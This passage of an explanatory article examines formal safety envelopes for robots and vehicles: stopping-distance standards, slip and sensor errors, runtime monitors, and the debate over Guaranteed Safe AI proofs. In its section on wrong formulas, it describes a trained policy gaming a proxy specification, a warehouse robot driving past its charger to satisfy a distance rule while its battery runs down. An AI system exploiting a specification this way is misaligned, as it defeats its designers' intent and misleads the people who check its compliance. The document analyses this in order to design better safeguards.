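To test an envelope in the field, a company would have to log the estimated state, the allowed actions and the executed action at every step. If a car executes a forbidden action, the software has an error. If the car stays in its envelope but another vehicle brakes harder than the model's limit, the model is wrong. One such event refutes the model, but no amount of driving without one can prove it correct. At ten steps per second, ten million steps take 278 hours. If none of those steps contradicts the model, the true rate could still be as high as one contradiction per 93 hours at 95% confidence. Consecutive steps are also similar, so the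 evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests.

### Industrial trucks and humanoids

Standards for driverless industrial trucks focus on detecting people and stopping in time. The main international standard, ISO 3691-4, requires trucks to detect people in their path and stop for them. Typically, a laser scanner monitors a protective field in front of the truck, and a separate safety controller stops the truck if anything enters it. This amounts to a simple temporal-logic rule:

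G (person in protective field → braking)

The field must be at least as long as the stopping distance. With a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², a truck needs 1.6 metres to stop from 2 m/s but only 0.55 metres from 1 m/s, before any safety margins. The controller can brake regardless of the planner's output, so the limit also works for a learned planner. But it may not help someone who steps into the field directly in front of the truck.

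The standard also sets reliability levels for these functions. The usual level for detecting people, performance level d, permits less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A thousand trucks that each run for 5,000 hours a year would average fewer than five such failures a year, and a failure injures someone only if a person is in the way. A proof about an envelope gives no failure rate, because it assumes the scanner, computer and brakes work. Yang and colleagues say their formulas could in principle help meet IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, but meeting it is outside the scope of their work.

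This approach is harder with humanoid robots, because an arm can hit or drop something while the base stands still. NVIDIA argues that safety methods built for structured environments no longer work once robots leave their cages. On 22 June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, which combines a computer, sensor connections and safety software, together with a laboratory that helps companies prepare for third-party certification. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety*, the first user is Agility, whose humanoids work for customers including Amazon and the logistics company GXO. A warehouse operator would need to know which motions the software blocks, and under what assumptions about people, loads and floors, to judge Halos as an action envelope.

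In August 2026, NVIDIA researchers published a note titled "Can Formal Methods Govern AI-Generated Robot Actions?". Their later notes are about software agents and cover permissions for things like network access, not a robot's movements. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, uses logic solvers to reason about changes to an agent's permissions. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, explains why the group is adopting Cedar, a language for permission rules that a program can compare automatically, and previews temporal rules as a future addition.

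In Europe, a new Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it will for the first time require a conformity assessment for machines with "self-evolving behavior", which could include any robot that runs on a large AI model. But it doesn't clearly define the requirements or describe how to certify such a machine. A manufacturer could submit a proof about an action envelope as part of its evidence, but the regulation doesn't specify whether this would be enough.

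## Errors in the model, the sensors and the specification

In the crossing model, the robot always moves exactly as far as it commands. On a dusty floor its wheels may slip, so suppose that every moving step can carry it up to one cell too far. At d = 4 and v = 2, the original envelope allows the robot to hold speed 2, since it needs only three cells to make that move and then stop. If it slips, it travels three cells instead of two and ends up one cell from the crossing, still at speed 2. The hardest braking slows it only to speed 1. If it slips again, it travels two cells with only one left and hits the barrier.

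The deletion algorithm can include the slip as a move of the surroundings. Each moving step until the robot stops may now take one extra cell, so the condition for a new speed w becomes

d ≥ w(w + 1)/2 + w

| New speed w | Free cells needed without slip | Free cells needed with slip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |

At d = 4 and v = 2, the robot must now slow to speed 1. The algorithm deletes seven of the 84 states instead of four. The original proof was correct, but it assumed that the robot never slips.

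### Why optimisation makes small errors matter

How often a slip leads to a violation depends on the policy. Suppose each moving step has a 1% chance of a slip, and a robot at speed 3 slows to 2, then to 1, then stops. Without slips, it travels six cells from the start of its last step at speed 3 until it stops.

| Free cells before the last step at speed 3 | Slips that cause a violation | Chance of a violation |
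|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 3% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.03% |
| 8 | 3 | 0.0001% |
| 9 | cannot happen | 0 |

The original envelope allows all four behaviours. A policy trained for speed in a simulator without slips learns the one in the first row, because braking earlier only makes it slower. One spare cell would make a violation a hundred times less likely, but training doesn't reward the policy for keeping it. Tests with a slow-moving robot could miss the error, because such a robot rarely gets this close to the limit. In the evasion task of Krasowski and colleagues, the policy's actions moved towards the edge of the permitted range during training.

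Training can also select for situations where the model's errors make the robot's behaviour look better than it is. Suppose a robot can approach the crossing along ten lines that all require the same stopping distance. The model's estimates for these lines have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. The line with the shortest estimate looks best, and that estimate is on average 31 centimetres too short. With a hundred lines to choose from, it is 50 centimetres too short. An engineer who checked the model on randomly chosen lines would find an average error close to zero.

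*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, argues that accurate predictions alone do not show that such a model is safe to plan with. This is because the model's errors can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when it is updated from new data.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably satisfies its specification for n steps in the model then satisfies it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ten steps per second, an eight-hour shift has 288,000 steps, so a 99% guarantee requires an ε of about one in 29 million. This ε must also hold in the situations that the trained policy brings about. If engineers measured it with a slower policy, it may be far too low for a faster one.

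### Wrong dynamics

A wrong model can make a shield useless. In Georgescu and colleagues' *Seaquest* tests, the submarine used oxygen faster than in the model behind its fixed shield, and it ran out in every run.

The usual remedy is to include a disturbance with a known bound, like the slip of up to one cell. This assumes that the bound is correct. If the robot can slip by two cells, holding speed 2 requires seven free cells, and the envelope computed for one cell is unsafe again. A slip of up to s cells adds s·w cells to the distance required for speed w, so the extra distance grows with speed. The robot must keep this extra distance even on clean floors, where it never slips.

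Engineers can reduce this drawback by measuring the disturbance. *Specification-Guided Safe Learning for Robotic Systems*, a book chapter, describes a simulated robot that measures it while driving. The robot moves in a square area of 25 regions, each one unit wide. The slope of the ground pushes it by an unknown amount of up to 0.4 units per step in each direction, and random noise adds at most another 0.2. The robot must reach a goal region without first entering a hazard.

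The robot estimates the effect of the slope with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a function to samples and gives an error bound for every point. The bound grows with distance from the samples. At every step the controller aims for the centre of a neighbouring region, half a unit from its edges. Since noise can push the robot up to 0.2 units off target, it is certain to land in the right region only if the error bound is below 0.3. Before the robot collects any data, the bound is 0.9, which is too large to give that certainty.

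From these bounds, the program calculates an interval for each transition probability. It then removes every state from which the robot can no longer reach the goal, and every action that might lead to such a state, much like the deletion algorithm. The robot drives in the remaining area for 250 steps to collect data, and the program recalculates the bounds. At first, the robot could use only the two columns of regions furthest from the goal. The usable area grew as the bounds shrank, and after 15 rounds on average, the program had a policy that reached the goal with a calculated probability of 1. It found such a policy in all ten runs, taking 48 seconds on average.

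The envelope in this method starts out very restrictive and becomes more permissive with data. But the probability of 1 is only as reliable as the error bounds:

- The simulation used bounds of two standard deviations. These cover a single point about 95% of the time, but the guarantee needs them to hold everywhere at once. The chapter gives a stricter formula for this purpose but did not use it in the simulation.
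- The program checked the bounds at 100 points per region, so it could miss a larger error between them.
- The simulated slope came from the same family of smooth functions that the estimator assumed. A real floor may have a kerb or an oil patch.

The computation also grows quickly. In a second simulation with 100 regions and several checkpoints, the combined model was about 12 times as large and the computation took 44 times as long, or 35 minutes. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a more general version, in which a robot keeps refining a learned model together with a simplified copy that a program can analyse. It presents this as a research direction, not a finished method.

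Another remedy is a runtime monitor, which compares the robot's movements with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious controller if they don't match. A robot that slips at d = 10 while holding speed 2 ends up at d = 7. It can then switch to the envelope for slippery floors and still stop in time. If the robot first slips at d = 4, the monitor still detects the slip, but the robot is already too close to guarantee that it will stop in time.

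To guarantee a recovery, the robot would need enough distance left after the first slip to stop even if it keeps slipping. At speed 2, one slip uses three cells and the braking afterwards may need two more. The new envelope requires the same five cells from the start, so in this example a monitor cannot replace the safety margin. The monitor can, however, reveal a wrong model while the robot still happens to have room to stop.

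### Wrong perception

An envelope assumes the robot's state is known, but a robot has only camera images, laser scans and wheel counts. Manganaris and colleagues link states to formulas with a labelling function, which maps each state to the propositions that are true in it. On a real robot, software must estimate these labels. If it mistakes a closed crossing for an open one, the estimated labels satisfy G (closed → ¬crossing) while the robot drives into the barrier. A log of those labels would show no violation.

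A margin also handles errors in measured quantities such as distance. If the measured distance can be wrong by up to one cell, the robot must subtract one cell before checking it against the envelope. On the slippery floor, holding speed 2 then requires a reading of 6 instead of 5. If no speed passes this stricter check, the robot brakes as hard as it can, which is safe because the previous check left enough room to brake.

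A true-or-false fact like *closed* has no such margin. A designer can use two sensors and treat the crossing as closed if either reports it closed. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that if two components fail independently, each at most once in n cases, both fail together at most once in n² cases. Two independent sensors that each miss a closed crossing once in 1,000 cases would both miss it once in a million. But if both are cameras, low sun might blind them at the same time. If this happened once in 10,000 cases, the combined failure rate would be about a hundred times the rate calculated for independent failures.

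The second sensor also makes the robot wait more often. If each sensor independently misreports an open crossing as closed 1% of the time, the robot stops unnecessarily at about 2% of open crossings.

Small errors in the input can also change a neural network's output unpredictably. Researchers often train policies with individual perturbed inputs, but this makes the policies robust only to the perturbations used. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues) instead passes whole sets of inputs through the network, so a single calculation covers every input in a set. For example, suppose a sensor reading x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and one unit of the network computes max(0, 2x − 1). Then 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the unit's output lies between 0 and 0.2.

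During training, the algorithm penalises large output sets, so the policy learns to react less to small changes in its input. Wendl and colleagues could formally verify the resulting policies for input perturbations up to nine times larger than with standard reinforcement learning. Training must balance this robustness against accuracy, because a policy that reacts too little to its sensors performs its task badly.

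The method assumes that the true input lies in the set. A range of brightness values for each pixel does not account for a plastic bag over the lens or a pallet that the camera cannot see. Training the policy this way also does not protect a shield that receives wrong information from the same sensors.

Nobody can write a formula that defines exactly which images contain a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend stating the requirement for the vehicle as a whole, such as keeping a certain distance from people. This makes the specification much simpler, but the proof still needs an assumption about how badly the vehicle's detector can fail.

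### Wrong formulas

The warehouse robot's charging rule counts the robot as charging whenever it is within 2 metres of the charger. A policy rewarded for deliveries could learn to drive past the charger every 20 minutes without stopping, which would satisfy the formula until the battery ran out. The mistake would never have shown up with a slower robot that always parked and connected.

Distance is a proxy here for what the designer wants, a charged battery. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a proxy may match people's intentions in normal situations but stop matching them once a system optimises against it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. They do not test this on robots. Because of this effect, they want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing a measure of safety higher. The charging formula meets this condition and still fails, because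 the reward for deliveries favours a policy that does the least needed to satisfy it.

Errors also occur when people or programs translate rules into formulas. In Yang and colleagues' household tests, the safety rate fell when no expert checked the formulas.

Review relies on the reviewers being able to imagine how a robot might exploit the formula. Software can help by comparing two versions of a rule. Given "within 2 metres of the charger" and "connected to the charger", a program can search for behaviour that satisfies only the first, such as driving past the charger. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could propose new specifications and generate such cases. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme on verification, Ammann expects this work to become more important as programs take over the search for proofs, leaving people mainly to check the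 specifications and assumptions, with tools that show them counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

Designers can also test a formula on recorded behaviour, as Maierhofer and colleagues did with German motorway traffic. This is a good way to find rules that are too strict, because ordinary drivers will appear to break them. It is less useful for finding loopholes, because the recorded drivers had no reason to exploit the formula. A better way to find loopholes is to train a policy in simulation to maximise reward inside the envelope, then have people watch its highest-scoring runs.

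Closing a loophole usually shrinks the envelope. If driving past the charger counts as a visit, each visit takes only seconds. If the robot must instead stay connected for five minutes at each visit and may be away for at most 20 minutes, it spends at least a fifth of its shift at the charger.

### Whether proofs can cover physical robots

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that safety-critical AI systems need more than tests. They propose that a developer provide a model of the world, a formal specification, and a proof or calculated bound that connects the two. Tests alone are reliable only if future conditions resemble the test conditions. For example, a self-driving car may complete a million miles safely, but its crash rate could rise if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

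They compare this with the history of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This shows the value of theory for physical structures, but engineers also had decades of experience with materials and collapses. Training a policy can also have the effect of searching for weaknesses in the engineer's calculation, which does not happen with a bridge.

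Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* disputes that such proofs can provide strong guarantees about the physical world. According to Dickson, a proof can at best apply to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. One of Dickson's examples is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers verified the design of the onboard software, but not the landing itself, and the proof did not rule out a defective transistor. A later reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, summarises and answers the objections.

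Every guarantee is about a model, but the reply is that a model can be correct without being exact, as long as it includes everything that might really happen. In the crossing example, it is enough to know that the robot slips by at most one cell, without knowing the friction under each wheel. Dickson's objection that a proof would need complete data about the initial conditions can be answered in the same way. A robot that knows its position to within one cell can subtract that cell to allow for the error. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people similarly, by allowing a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one.

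This answers the objection about exactness, but a proof cannot establish the bound itself, which is that the robot never slips by more than one cell. Support for the bound has to come from measurements, regular cleaning and well-maintained wheels.

A bound that is wide enough to be certain may be useless. If engineers allow for slips of up to nine cells to cover an oil spill, holding speed 2 requires 21 free cells, so the robot could never drive at that speed in an aisle with 20. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* rejects the claim that models can be both reliably correct and precise enough to be useful. The envelopes for warehouse robots and vehicles show that models can be precise enough when engineers control or restrict the surroundings. The objection is stronger for public roads, because the friction under another car's tyres can change within metres.

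Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot shows that a simplified model can be useful. The robot trained entirely in a simulation that used three additional springs to represent the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, and it played well enough to beat most people. However, the simplification had no certified error bound. A table-tennis robot can lose many points to model errors and still win, but even one such error may be unacceptable in a vehicle.

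Dickson also objects that guarantees may hold only for short periods. This is less of a problem for many robots. The reply describes a design, similar to the fail-safe trajectories for cars, in which a program checks only whether a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety after the next few steps. This design works less well for a drone or a walking robot, which cannot stop safely by switching off its motors.

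A guarantee of the form "if the robot slips by at most one cell, it never enters the closed crossing" does not establish that the condition holds. A runtime monitor can check the condition, so monitoring is still useful, contrary to the commenter's further argument that a real guarantee would make it pointless. Dalrymple and colleagues include such monitors in their design for a self-driving car. Their car would follow a detailed set of rules in the situations its model covers, and a smaller set of core rules elsewhere. Their household robot example is much less developed. Its specification requires that no harm come to people but does not define harm for a robot that carries hot tea or helps someone out of bed.

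A correct proof may not apply to a particular machine. Ammann notes that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in front of them. Two robots of the same model can have different software versions, and one may have worn brakes. An operator therefore has to inspect the hardware regularly, which adds to the cost of the guarantee.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has cancelled a planned second funding call for applications that combine software with physical systems, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The £59 million programme, which Ammann now directs, might otherwise have provided further evidence on physical systems. It now concentrates on verification tools and cybersecurity, though existing first-phase projects will continue to their scheduled end. ARIA attributes the change to unexpectedly fast progress in AI, not to any failure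 of proofs about physical systems.
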